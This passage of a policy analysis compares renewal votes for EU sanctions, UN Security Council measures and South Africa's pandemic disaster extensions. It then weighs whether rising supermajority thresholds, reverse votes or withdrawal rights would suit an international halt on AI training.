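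The Council's right to do this is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is in effect permanent and still mainly a matter of foreign policy, so deciding it by qualified majority violates the treaties. The regulation's preamble justifies the freeze on economic grounds, attributing lower growth, expensive energy and higher defense spending to the war and arguing that returning the money would worsen all three. This explains why the Council might want an economic measure, but the objection is still serious because two of the Council's conditions for ending the ban, peace and reparations, are also obvious foreign policy aims.

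The change covered only the central bank's assets, so France, Luxembourg and Slovakia could still bargain over the individual listings nine months later. Duval argues that the treaties already allow majority votes on many sanctions, for example when the Council implements a decision that the governments have already taken unanimously. Most governments have resisted making this normal practice because they fear losing their own vetoes, even if Hungary's annoys them.

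### Renewal votes in the UN Security Council

As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia can veto any renewal there. Since 2020, it has used its veto to narrow and then end one measure, and to end the monitoring of another.

In July 2014 all 15 members of the Security Council voted for resolution 2165, which allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Russia, Syria's ally, wanted aid to go through Damascus instead. In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have kept three crossings open. Three weeks later the Council approved two crossings for six months. In July 2020 it approved only one, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border.

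The authorization for that last crossing expired on 10 July 2023. The next day Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal that 13 members supported. A rival Russian draft for a six-month renewal won only two votes. Nearly every member wanted some form of the arrangement to continue, but no version could pass. The Syrian government then allowed the UN to use the crossing, but it could withdraw that consent.

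In the North Korean case, a panel of eight experts monitored how well states were applying UN sanctions and reported to the Council, which had to renew the panel's mandate each year. The Council postponed the 2024 vote from 22 March to allow more negotiation, but the talks apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, while 13 members voted for it and China abstained.

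Russia had repeatedly agreed to renew the panel in earlier years. Lederer (2024) reported Western accusations that Russia wanted to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Such purchases would violate the same sanctions. The panel stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*). The sanctions stayed in force because they did not depend on this vote.

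*Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reported that the United States began looking for another way to monitor the sanctions after the veto. In October 2024, 11 governments set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish its findings but has no Security Council mandate. An AI council that renewed its inspectors' mandate separately from its halt could likewise end up with a halt in force and nobody authorized to check it.

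In the vote on Iran, by contrast, failure brought sanctions back. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore ensure their return by vetoing that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure in August 2025.

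On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Security Council to continue sanctions relief for Iran, according to the United Nations. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favor (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A second draft to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

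| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Syria: two crossings for six months | 11 | 0 | 4 | passed |
| 11 July 2020 | Syria: one crossing for 12 months | 12 | 0 | 3 | passed |
| 11 July 2023 | Syria: one crossing for nine months | 13 | 1 | 1 | failed, Russian veto |
| 28 March 2024 | North Korea: expert panel for one year | 13 | 1 | 1 | failed, Russian veto |
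| 19 September 2025 | Iran: continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | failed, too few votes |
| 26 September 2025 | Iran: extend sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | failed, too few votes |

The Iran vote is weak evidence about blocking minorities, since 11 of the 15 members declined to support sanctions relief and the measure would have failed under a simple majority. But it does show how much the default outcome of a failed vote matters. The designers of the nuclear deal knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they had the old ones return automatically unless members voted to prevent it.

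### South Africa's pandemic emergency

South Africa's constitution has a rising threshold for renewing a state of emergency, but the government did not declare one during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 15 March 2020 a minister instead declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act, an ordinary law from 2002. The government then imposed a lockdown, a curfew and limits on gatherings. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister can extend it one month at a time with a notice in the official gazette.

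Parliament does not vote on these extensions, and the Act sets no limit on their number. After about 20 months the minister had made 18, according to an article in The Conversation by members of a team that the government had set up to evaluate its response. If the government had declared a state of emergency instead and taken the longest extension allowed each time, it would have had to win six votes at the 60% threshold in the same period.

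The governing ANC could not have won those votes alone, because it had taken 230 of the 400 seats in the 2019 election, ten short of 60%. Ackerman's complaint that the ANC could renew an emergency indefinitely on a party-line vote was therefore out of date by 2020. The threshold would have given other parties some say over the lockdown from about July of that year.

The government did not necessarily choose the Act to avoid these votes. The article in The Conversation gives a legal reason for the choice, which is that a state of emergency requires a threat to the life of the nation. The Act is also the milder instrument, because regulations made under it remain subject to the ordinary limits, whereas a state of emergency allows the government to suspend many constitutional rights.

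The opposition Democratic Alliance challenged the Act in court. It argued that the Act gave the minister too much lawmaking power, allowed what was in effect a state of emergency without the constitutional procedure, and failed to require proper oversight by the National Assembly. It wanted the Assembly to be able to overturn the minister's regulations. Two of the three High Court judges upheld the Act, and the party appealed.

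The appeal failed on 30 April 2024. In the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024), Judge Molemela, with three colleagues agreeing, gave ten reasons why the Act did not delegate too much power. One was that each extension lasts only a month. Molemela added that every extension must meet the same conditions as the original declaration, and that objective facts must show the need for it.

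The court therefore treated short extensions as a safeguard even though no legislature votes on them. A judge can overturn an extension that lacks a factual basis. But a legislator who accepts the facts and still thinks the restrictions have gone on too long cannot vote to end them, and rising thresholds exist to protect that kind of objection.

### Why some measures lapsed and others survived

One government's vote could end the EU listings, the Syrian aid authorization or the North Korean panel, but the results were quite different, partly because of what the objectors wanted. Hungary, Slovakia, France and Luxembourg asked for a few names to be removed, which the others could accept without losing the sanctions as a whole. If the Western accusations are right, Russia wanted the North Korean panel to stop looking at its arms purchases, and no small concession would have achieved that.

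A concession does little damage to a measure that has many separate parts. Removing two billionaires leaves more than 3,000 listings in force. A halt on AI training might apply to only a handful of developers, so exempting one could defeat most of its purpose. The Syrian case is closer to the AI example, because supporters had only four crossings to bargain with and each served different areas.

Outcomes also depended on whether supporters had another way to act, because a high renewal threshold reliably ends a measure only if no other rule lets the same people do much the same thing. EU governments found a treaty article that needed only a qualified majority, and South Africa's government had an ordinary law that needed no vote. In Trinidad and Tobago, the government turned to an ordinary bill the day after its emergency expired. The Security Council had no equivalent for Syria, since the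 only other way to get permission was to ask the Syrian government.

The changes of legal basis also weaken Ackerman's argument that an escalator, unlike a fixed limit, would not tempt a government to break the law. Supporters in the EU moved their measure to a different legal basis while it was still in force, because they expected that a renewal might fail. Under a rising threshold, supporters know months in advance when renewal will become harder, so they have both a reason and the time to do the same.

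All the cases in which one state had a veto make the danger of blocked renewals look greater than it is in a council with equal votes. In the 15-member Security Council, an 80% threshold would require 12 votes. The Syrian and North Korean renewals each received 13, so both would have passed at that threshold if no state had held a veto. In the EU, 80% of the 27 members means 22 votes, so blocking a renewal would take six governments.

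| Vote | Known objectors or votes in favor | Result at 80% with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| EU listings, September 2025 | two objectors out of 27 | passes |
| EU listings, September 2026 | three governments seeking removals, out of 27 | passes |
| Syrian crossing, July 2023 | 13 in favor out of 15 | passes |
| North Korean panel, March 2024 | 13 in favor out of 15 | passes |
| Iran sanctions relief, September 2025 | 4 in favor out of 15 | fails |

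On these numbers, only the proposals that most members did not want would have failed. The comparison is imperfect because governments behave differently under different rules. Under unanimity, a government that dislikes a measure can stay silent and let Hungary take the blame for blocking it. If blocking took six votes, some of those silent governments might have to oppose the measure openly, or might decide that opposing it was not worth the effort.

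The five-member council would fare much worse, because A from May and B from July could each block a renewal alone, as a permanent member of the Security Council can. Russia's change of course on North Korea shows that a state's past votes to renew are weak evidence about its next vote if its interests have changed.

### The renewals that made no news

These cases are well known because something went wrong or nearly did. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia were renewed about 20 times at six-month intervals before June 2026 and never lapsed, and most of those votes attracted little attention. Looking only at Syria, North Korea and Iran would therefore exaggerate how often a veto ends a measure. Those failures show that a measure can lapse, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

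Famous votes can also make vetoes look less powerful than they are. Diplomats often know before a vote what a veto state will accept, and they may weaken the draft to avoid a public defeat. The measure then passes easily and looks like a routine renewal. Other measures never reach a vote because their supporters expect to lose. The South African case involved no renewal vote, and much of the public record exists because a political party went to court.

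A fairer test would list every measure due to expire in one council over one period and record whether each passed unchanged, passed in a narrower form, moved to another legal basis or lapsed. The four consecutive renewals of the EU listings in 2025 and 2026 are a very small sample of this kind. All four passed, and in two of them governments clearly won removals that they had demanded for political reasons. This period drew attention because Hungary and Slovakia were causing trouble, so two in four is probably higher than the rate over the whole life of the sanctions.

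## Whether rising thresholds suit an emergency halt on AI work

Governments negotiating a halt on AI training would have to agree on how it continues and how it ends. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this question has received little attention because most authors have focused on the restrictions themselves.

### What AI proposals say about continuing a halt

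*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed.

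An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Under Article III, the head of that body can make urgent changes to the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

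This is a renewal vote that requires unanimity from the start. If the technical body tightened the limits after an incident, either country could restore the ordinary limits a month later by withholding its approval. But those limits are already strict, whereas in the 15-member council a failed vote allows training of any size.

The draft treaty also uses vetoes in the opposite direction, to prevent training runs. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations cannot start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing, so either side can block it. The technical body can also pause a run that shows worrying capabilities until it considers the run safe. The pause has no time limit, although the Executive Council's general veto would presumably apply to it.

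Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries and recommends a fixed term, such as five years with a possible two-year extension. A new organization, set up at the start, would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

Finke sees two weaknesses in a fixed term that ends with a vote on extension. Developers who expect the vote to fail will spend the term preparing to scale up, and everyone with an interest in the outcome can time their lobbying to the expiry date. Both problems would be worse under a rising threshold with a vote every two months, since lobbyists would need to win over fewer governments to block each successive extension.

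Neither proposal appears to use a rising threshold. Existing rules on AI are even less specific about how a stop should end. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. A drafter who wanted a rising threshold for AI would probably have to adapt one from Ackerman or a national constitution.

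### Four premises behind a rising threshold

Applying Ackerman's scheme to an AI halt makes sense if four things are true:

- Emergency powers tend to outlast the need for them.
- If the danger is real, 80% of the members will still vote to renew.
- The minority that gains a veto is the group that needs protection.
- Ending the measure too early does less harm than ending it too late.

Ackerman had detention in mind, and all four are plausible there. They are less secure for a halt on AI training.

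### Do emergency powers outlast the need for them?

A 1976 US law requires Congress to review each national emergency every six months. According to Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Congress had utterly failed to do so, and the emergencies stayed in force. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, adds that Congress had never used its power under the same law to reverse a president's declaration. Congress has since done so at least once, when it ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

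This record supports an automatic lapse, but requiring a simple majority at each renewal would also provide one. The higher thresholds matter only if a majority would keep voting for a measure that is no longer needed. An example in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies* (Minow 2006) suggests this can happen. Congress renewed the USA PATRIOT Act more than four years after the attacks of 2001 and made all but two of its provisions permanent. Minow concludes that time had not calmed the sense of emergency.

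Fewer groups have reason to defend a training halt than a detention power. Security services gain authority from emergency powers and usually want to keep them. A government that halts its own AI industry gives up revenue and perhaps military advantage, and its companies will press it to lift the halt. States that want to hold back a rival add some pressure to keep the halt, and Finke warns that somebody might spend heavily to keep an agreement in force after AI development had become safe.

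On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the known method of getting around the models' safeguards. This was a single government's order about the use of models, so it is weak evidence of how long a treaty's halt on training would last. But it shows that a halt can end without a vote, because a specific fault has been fixed.

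### Would a real danger still command 80%?

Ackerman predicts that his escalator will end emergencies within six or eight months "except in the most awful circumstances". He would allow an emergency to begin only after a major attack, not on intelligence that one is imminent. Every legislator would therefore have seen the danger, and would see it again if the attacks continued.

Governments may find an AI danger harder to judge than a terrorist threat. A halt that works prevents incidents, so after six quiet months, in July, they will not know whether the danger has passed or the halt is containing it. Detaining terrorists creates the same uncertainty, but police and courts can examine the suspects, while nobody can examine an untrained model.

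Even if most governments judge the evidence well, a few that always refuse can defeat a renewal. Suppose the danger is real and each government that votes on the evidence has a 90% chance of recognizing it. If all 15 vote on the evidence, the July renewal has a 94% chance of passing. The chance falls to 84% if one frontier-AI state always refuses, 62% if two do and 28% if three do. In March, when renewal needs only nine votes, it would still have a 97% chance of passing if three states always refused.

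An 80% renewal threshold is a fairly reliable test of danger when all council members base their votes on the danger, but three members who will refuse renewal whatever the evidence make it a poor one.

### Does the veto go to those who need protection?

Ackerman expects a frightened majority to go too far, and wants to empower politicians with "firmer backbones or less panicky constituents". Governments could also overreact after an AI incident. Frontier-AI states have the most technical expertise, and they might be right that the others are overreacting. But their commercial interest in refusing to renew a halt would make this hard to judge.

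Ackerman also imagines a killer virus escaping from a government laboratory in New Mexico. Infection takes 60 days to show up in tests. Any one neighbor of the laboratory is very unlikely to have the virus, but a single carrier could start an epidemic. Ackerman argues that a 60-day quarantine would be morally acceptable if the authorities treated the neighbors decently and compensated them for their losses. He relies on these protections and does not propose letting the neighbors vote to end the quarantine.

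AI developers under a halt are in a similar position. Most of their training runs might be harmless, but nobody can yet tell which ones. Ackerman's reasoning gives them a good claim to compensation and a weaker one to a veto. The comparison is less helpful when the halt has no clear end. The neighbors know a test will settle the matter on day 60, whereas Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades. A frontier-AI state could reasonably want some control over a restriction that long.

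States without AI industries need protection too, because a training run abroad may endanger their citizens as much as anyone else's. Once the halt lapses, they have no say over such training through the council.

### Is it better to end too early or too late?

When emergency powers allow detention, erring on the side of ending them early is fairly safe, because the harm to a detainee grows every month and the police keep their ordinary powers once the emergency ends.

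A halt on AI training that lasts too long also does harm. It delays useful products, including medical ones that might save lives, and may allow countries outside the agreement to catch up. But the council can correct this mistake at the next vote. If the halt ends too early and a developer trains a system that escapes human control, the mistake may be impossible to correct. Scher and colleagues regard this loss of control as a greater and less reversible risk than unemployment, misuse or war caused by AI.

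A higher threshold makes the council less likely to renew the halt after the danger has passed, but more likely to let it lapse while the danger remains. To compare these risks, suppose each government that votes on the evidence has a 90% chance of voting to renew if the danger remains, and a 50% chance if it has passed, because some governments will still be worried.

| States voting on the evidence | Votes needed | Halt ends although the danger remains | Halt continues although the danger has passed |
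|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 9 | less than 0.1% | 30% |
| All 15 | 12 | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| 12, with three that always refuse | 9 | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 12, with three that always refuse | 12 | 72% | less than 0.1% |

Suppose also that the danger is equally likely to have passed or to remain. If all 15 states vote on the evidence, raising the quota from nine to 12 is worthwhile unless ending the halt too early does more than about five times as much harm as continuing it too long. If three states refuse renewal whatever the evidence, raising the quota is worthwhile only if continuing too long does more than nine times as much harm as ending too early.

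Anyone who believes a premature end could be catastrophic would put its relative harm far above five and so reject the higher quota in both cases. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is a repeat of the original incident, and that the halt is very expensive, might accept the higher quota in the first case. Whether there are fixed refusals therefore matters about as much as the disagreement over how dangerous AI is.

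### Objections to Ackerman's scheme

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object that Ackerman's proposed emergency powers are too broad and too brief. They expect the most effective work against terrorism to be unglamorous and continuous, such as translating and collating information. That work requires narrow powers that are always available.

Ackerman replies that the risk of a second attack is highest soon after the first, because a competent group will have planned several attacks in advance. Broad powers give the security services the time they need to work out whom to suspect.

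This reply suits some AI incidents better than others. If a flaw in one training method caused the incident, developers might find and fix it in a few months. If the incident happened because developers cannot reliably control very capable systems, the danger will last until somebody learns how to control them, and Tribe and Gudridge's objection applies in full.

A treaty could meet part of their objection by making the narrow duties permanent, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors, and subjecting only the halt to renewal. Ackerman would probably dislike this, since he wants one vote on the whole package of powers. His critic David Cole argued that different powers may need different time limits. Ackerman accepts that this may be true in the abstract, but fears that politicians would avoid responsibility if they could extend some powers and end others. If an AI council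 voted on a single package, four states could end the inspections along with the halt. Governments would then be unable to see what developers were doing just as large training runs resumed.

Tribe and Gudridge also worry about how repeated votes affect the voters. Drawing on Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, they suggest that doubters may fall silent as a consensus grows, and that like-minded groups drift toward extremes. Ackerman answers that Sunstein's evidence comes from juries, and that experienced politicians are harder to sway. Delegates who vote on instructions from their capitals should be even harder to sway in the council chamber, though their governments can put pressure on one another outside it.

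Another objection is that the scheme defeats itself. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem rules out his solution. In *Inside or Outside the System?*, Posner and Vermeule explain why. Ackerman believes that legislators panic in emergencies and that presidents use emergencies to expand their powers. But the escalator would be an ordinary statute, so panicking legislators could repeal it by a simple majority, with the president urging them on. Minow adds that they could do this when the supermajority vote fell due. Ackerman had already conceded in his reply that a majority might repeal the rule in a panic or pass another law to get around it.

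The objection is much weaker against a treaty, which a simple majority of the parties cannot normally change. The eight states that started the halt in January could not abolish the 80% requirement in July. This makes the rule more dependable but a badly chosen threshold harder to correct. If the danger proved worse than the drafters had expected, the other members would probably need the blocking states' agreement to lower the threshold.

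Vermeule's point still applies in another form. People propose an international halt because they expect governments and companies to race each other. If they are right, a rule that lets four governments end the halt depends on those governments showing the restraint they lacked before.

A government unwilling to stop AI work alone may still want everyone to stop. Scher and colleagues describe companies racing toward superintelligence as caught in a collective action problem, at least if they worry about catastrophe. A government in that position has good reason to vote to renew the halt, since its vote helps hold back its rivals. This reasoning does not apply to a state that expects to win the race.

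### A fading danger and a growing danger

Suppose the 15 governments agree on the risk of catastrophe if training resumes, but differ in how much risk they will accept. The most cautious votes for a halt if the risk is at least 0.5%, the next if it is at least 1%, and so on in steps of half a percentage point, up to 7.5% for the least cautious. Eight governments therefore vote for a halt when the risk is 4%, and 12 when it is 6%.

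In one case, the risk starts at 6% and slowly falls as researchers learn what went wrong. In the other, it starts at 4% and slowly rises.

| Vote | Votes needed | Risk needed for renewal | Fading danger | Growing danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 4% | 6%, 12 votes | 4%, 8 votes |
| March | 9 | 4.5% | 5%, 10 votes | 4.5%, 9 votes |
| May | 11 | 5.5% | 4.5%, 9 votes: lapses | 5%, 10 votes: lapses |
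| July | 12 | 6% | 4%, 8 supporters | 5.5%, 11 supporters |
| September | 12 | 6% | 3.5%, 7 supporters | 6%, 12 supporters |

As the danger fades, the halt lapses in May. If every renewal needed only a simple majority, it would last until September. Someone who thinks governments are generally too cautious would welcome the earlier end. But training resumes at a risk of 4.5%, above the 4% that would have been enough to start a halt in January.

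Support for the halt increases at every vote as the danger grows, but the halt still lapses in May. The risk would have to rise by half between January and July to keep it in force. Rising thresholds suit measures that become harder to justify over time, whereas the case for this halt gets stronger.

Under Ackerman's rule for restarting an emergency, a new halt would still need 70% in May but only 60% in July. The council could restart the halt in July with its 11 supporters, but developers could train without restriction in the two months before then.

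The danger could plausibly grow during a halt. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data quickly increase what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation, which is why their treaty restricts research as well as training. If a halt covered only large training runs, this research could continue, and the first run after six months might produce a more capable model than the one the council had stopped. The schedule itself could add to the danger because, as Finke warns, developers expecting the halt to lapse would spend those months getting ready.

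### Models of voting while learning

Economists have studied how groups should vote when their members learn more over time. Two of the models below are relevant to whether a threshold should change, though none is about AI.

In *Learning While Voting* (2010), Bruno Strulovici models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one by majority vote. The risky option benefits only some members, and they learn whether they benefit only while the group is trying it. Strulovici finds that the group experiments too little, because members fear that the majority will keep the risky option if it turns out to be bad for them, or abandon it if it turns out to be good for them.

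If the halt is the risky option, the model partly supports a rising threshold. A state that has seen no benefit after six months has reason to doubt that it ever will, so the council would need more states that already know they benefit to justify extending the halt. A higher threshold would also reassure states that fear being stuck with a halt that harms them, though it would worry those that expect to gain from one.

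The result changes if training is the risky option and the halt is the safe one. In Strulovici's model, the group learns nothing while it plays safe, so the passage of time alone gives no reason to change the threshold. Real governments could learn from safety research during a halt, but then the findings should change their votes, and a rising threshold goes up on schedule whether or not there are any findings.

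Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn's *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions and Optimal Majority Rules* (2012) models a group that can carry out an irreversible project now or wait until its members know more about whether they want it. The best rule in their model requires a supermajority to go ahead.

Resuming AI training may be irreversible, so by this reasoning ending the halt should require a supermajority. A rising renewal threshold instead requires one to continue it. By July, four of the 15 governments can end the halt against the wishes of the other 11. The model is an imperfect fit because its voters are learning about their own tastes rather than a shared danger, but a shared and possibly catastrophic danger would seem to strengthen the case for caution.

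### Blocking a renewal compared with withdrawing

Frontier-AI states may refuse to join a council that can halt their industries for as long as a majority wishes. Finke expects governments to change their assessments of AI faster than in other policy areas, and so to prefer agreements with a plausible way out. Without one, they are more likely to break the agreement. A halt without the leading states would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

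A rising threshold is one way to provide an exit, and a right to withdraw is another. The drafters would need to address withdrawal explicitly because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

| | Blocking the July renewal | Withdrawing on Finke's terms |
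|---|---|---|
| States needed | four of 15 | one |
| Who may resume training | every member | only the state that leaves |
| Warning to the others | none required | four months |
| Public explanation | none, and a state can simply stay away | an announcement, citing extraordinary events |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a competitor could appear. In the scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is shorter than in most international agreements.

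In the five-member council, state A could free itself from the halt on 1 May in two ways. It could refuse to renew the halt that day, which would let developers in all five states resume training at once. Or it could give four months' notice on 1 January and leave on 1 May. The other four states would then have four months to offer concessions or prepare sanctions, and they would remain bound by the halt after A left.

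Withdrawal also has a disadvantage, since a state that leaves can train new models while its rivals are still bound. This head start could make leaving more attractive than blocking renewal, which releases every state at once. A state that fears its rivals might hesitate to free them all. But the head start would probably be short. If A left, B would have a strong reason to give notice as well, and the halt could collapse one withdrawal at a time.

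Members may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires a departing state to explain which extraordinary events led it to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal, but according to Finke, the United Nations does not recognize that withdrawal as legitimate. The dispute concerned only North Korea, and the treaty continued to bind the other members.

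If a treaty already allows withdrawal, frontier-AI states do not need a rising threshold to escape an unreasonable halt. For them, it mainly adds a way to release their rivals and partners at the same time, without leaving the council. Smaller states may value it more. A small state that wanted the halt to end might not dare to leave alone and face sanctions, but it could safely join three others in not voting for renewal.

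## Voting rules that limit the power to block

A council can require regular votes to renew a halt without letting four governments, or a single very large one, end it. To do this, drafters can lower the highest threshold, change how the council counts opponents, or change what happens after a failed vote. Unless stated otherwise, the survival figures below again assume that each state independently has an 80% chance of supporting the halt at each vote.

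### Stopping the rise at 70%

If the threshold stops rising at 70%, the July vote and every later one require 11 of the 15 members instead of 12, and it always takes five refusals to end the halt. The halt's chance of surviving all four votes rises from 53% to 68%, and its chance of lasting through November rises from 22% to 48%. Under South Africa's constitution, the threshold stops rising even lower, at 60%.

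A cap of two-thirds would help much more than one of 70%, even though the two are close. Two-thirds of 15 is exactly ten, so blocking would take six states instead of the five needed at 70%, and the halt would survive all four votes 86% of the time.

A lower quota also makes it easier to extend an unnecessary halt. If each government has only a 50% chance of voting yes, a July renewal passes 1.8% of the time with a quota of 12, 5.9% with 11 and 15% with ten.

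A cap at 70% also does little to limit large states' power to block. In the five-member council, B never gains a veto, but A still has one from May, and survival rises only from 32% to 39%. With a cap at 60%, A could never end the halt alone, and survival would be 56%.

### Requiring more than one opponent

A council can keep a few large states from blocking a proposal by requiring a minimum number of opponents as well as a minimum weight. The EU requires at least four opposing states. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, list 19 groups of three countries that have enough people to block a proposal in a 27-member EU but too few members to do so. Twelve of these groups consist of Germany, France and one other country. In Petróczy and Csató's formal version of the rule, a proposal that falls short on population still passes if 24 of the 27 states support it.

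If blocking requires at least two opponents, a renewal in the five-member council passes when it reaches the quota or when only one state refuses. A and B both lose their vetoes, and the chance that the halt is renewed at all four votes rises from 32% to 46%. For each of them, Coleman's measure of the power to prevent the July renewal falls from 1 to 0.71. The rule changes nothing in the 15-member council, where blocking already takes at least four states.

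The weakness of this rule is that A can still block renewal with any one of the other four states. If A always refuses, the other four must all vote yes every time, and the halt survives 3% of the time. Requiring at least three opponents to block each renewal would raise the survival rate to 73% in the original case. But from May any three states could then renew the halt, including C, D and E with 35 of the 100 votes, so A and B's extra votes would give them no advantage.

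Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, counted 48 vetoes by EU governments since mid-2011, 21 of them by Hungary, according to Euronews. Requiring at least two opponents to block a decision would have defeated any of those vetoes that Hungary cast alone, but it would not have helped when Slovakia shared Hungary's demands over the sanctions listings in 2025.

### Reversing the vote

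Under a reverse vote, a measure continues unless enough members vote to end it. If ending the halt takes a simple majority of the 15-member council, the halt has a 98% chance of lasting through all four votes.

If every member votes, an ordinary simple-majority renewal is as likely as a reverse vote to keep the halt in force, because one side must have at least eight of the 15 votes. The results can differ when states are absent. If seven vote to continue, five vote to end and three are absent, an ordinary renewal fails, but a reverse vote leaves the halt in force. Under a reverse vote, a government that wants the halt to end must therefore vote against it openly and find seven others to do the same.

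Arms control treaties use reverse votes for inspections, where delay could let a state hide evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member state can demand an inspection of a site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Most other substantive decisions need two-thirds, or 28 votes, according to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, which runs the convention.

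The nuclear test-ban treaty uses a reverse vote only after an inspection has begun. According to the Centre for International Law's unofficial text of the treaty, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), 30 of the council's 51 members must vote yes to start an inspection. The inspectors must report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members (26) vote within 72 hours to stop it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the members object.

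This is nearly the opposite of Ackerman's escalator, because supporters face the hardest vote at the start. The treaty has not entered into force, so no council has tried these rules.

The EU adopted a reverse vote because a blocking minority had stopped it from enforcing its budget rules. *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis* (Seng and Biesenbender, 2012) describes how France and Germany, both running excessive deficits, formed a blocking minority in 2003 and persuaded the Council to suspend the procedures against them. By 2010 the EU had never imposed a sanction for an excessive deficit.

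Under the 2011 reform, the European Commission can recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP for a country that has not acted to correct its deficit. According to *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the fine takes effect unless the Council of the European Union rejects it by a qualified majority within ten days. The Council can also amend the recommendation by the same majority. The Council said the aim was to make sanctions more automatic.

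In Seng and Biesenbender's model, France and Italy could block a sanction against Germany by themselves under the old rule, but under the new reverse vote they would have to persuade enough other governments to form a qualified majority against it. The reform also gave the Commission more power, since its recommendations are now hard to reject. An AI council with a reverse vote would similarly give more influence to whoever writes the terms of the halt.

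The main drawback of a reverse vote is that a halt could become permanent, which Ackerman wanted to avoid. Suppose again that three states always refuse, while each of the other 12 has a 90% chance of supporting the halt if the danger remains and a 50% chance if it has passed. A reverse vote in July would end a necessary halt only 0.4% of the time, compared with 72% under a quota of 12. But it would continue an unnecessary halt 19% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% under the quota.

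Requiring more than a simple majority to end the halt would increase this risk. If ending it took the votes of three-quarters of the members, as in the chemical weapons treaty, 12 of the 15 would have to agree, and four states could keep the halt in force against the wishes of the other 11.

An absolute time limit can contain the danger. An inspection under the test-ban treaty lasts at most 60 days, unless a majority of all council members votes to extend it by up to 70 more. It ends after 130 days even if every council member wants it to continue.

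The test-ban negotiations suggest that powerful states will resist a reverse vote on a measure aimed at them. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that the United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel feared spying and harassment, and wanted to require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority to approve inspections. When the chair proposed a simple majority in favor, China indicated that it could not sign. The United States finally accepted a threshold of 30 votes out of 51, or 59%.

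A similar compromise in the 15-member council would require nine votes to start a halt and eight to end it. The halt of 1 January had only eight supporters, so it would not have begun under this rule.

### Excluding the state under restriction

Both inspection treaties bar the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection from voting. The EU excludes a country from votes on its own deficit. When an AI council votes on restraining developers in particular states, it could exclude those states from the vote and from the total used to calculate the quota.

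The table shows the chance that a necessary halt passes the July vote when each state voting on the evidence has a 90% chance of supporting it.

| Frontier-AI states that always refuse | If they vote | If the council excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 84% |
| Two | 62% | 87% |
| Three | 28% | 89% |

Excluding one state has no effect because 80% of 14 rounds up to 12, the same quota as before. Exclusion helps only if the council excludes enough states to lower the quota.

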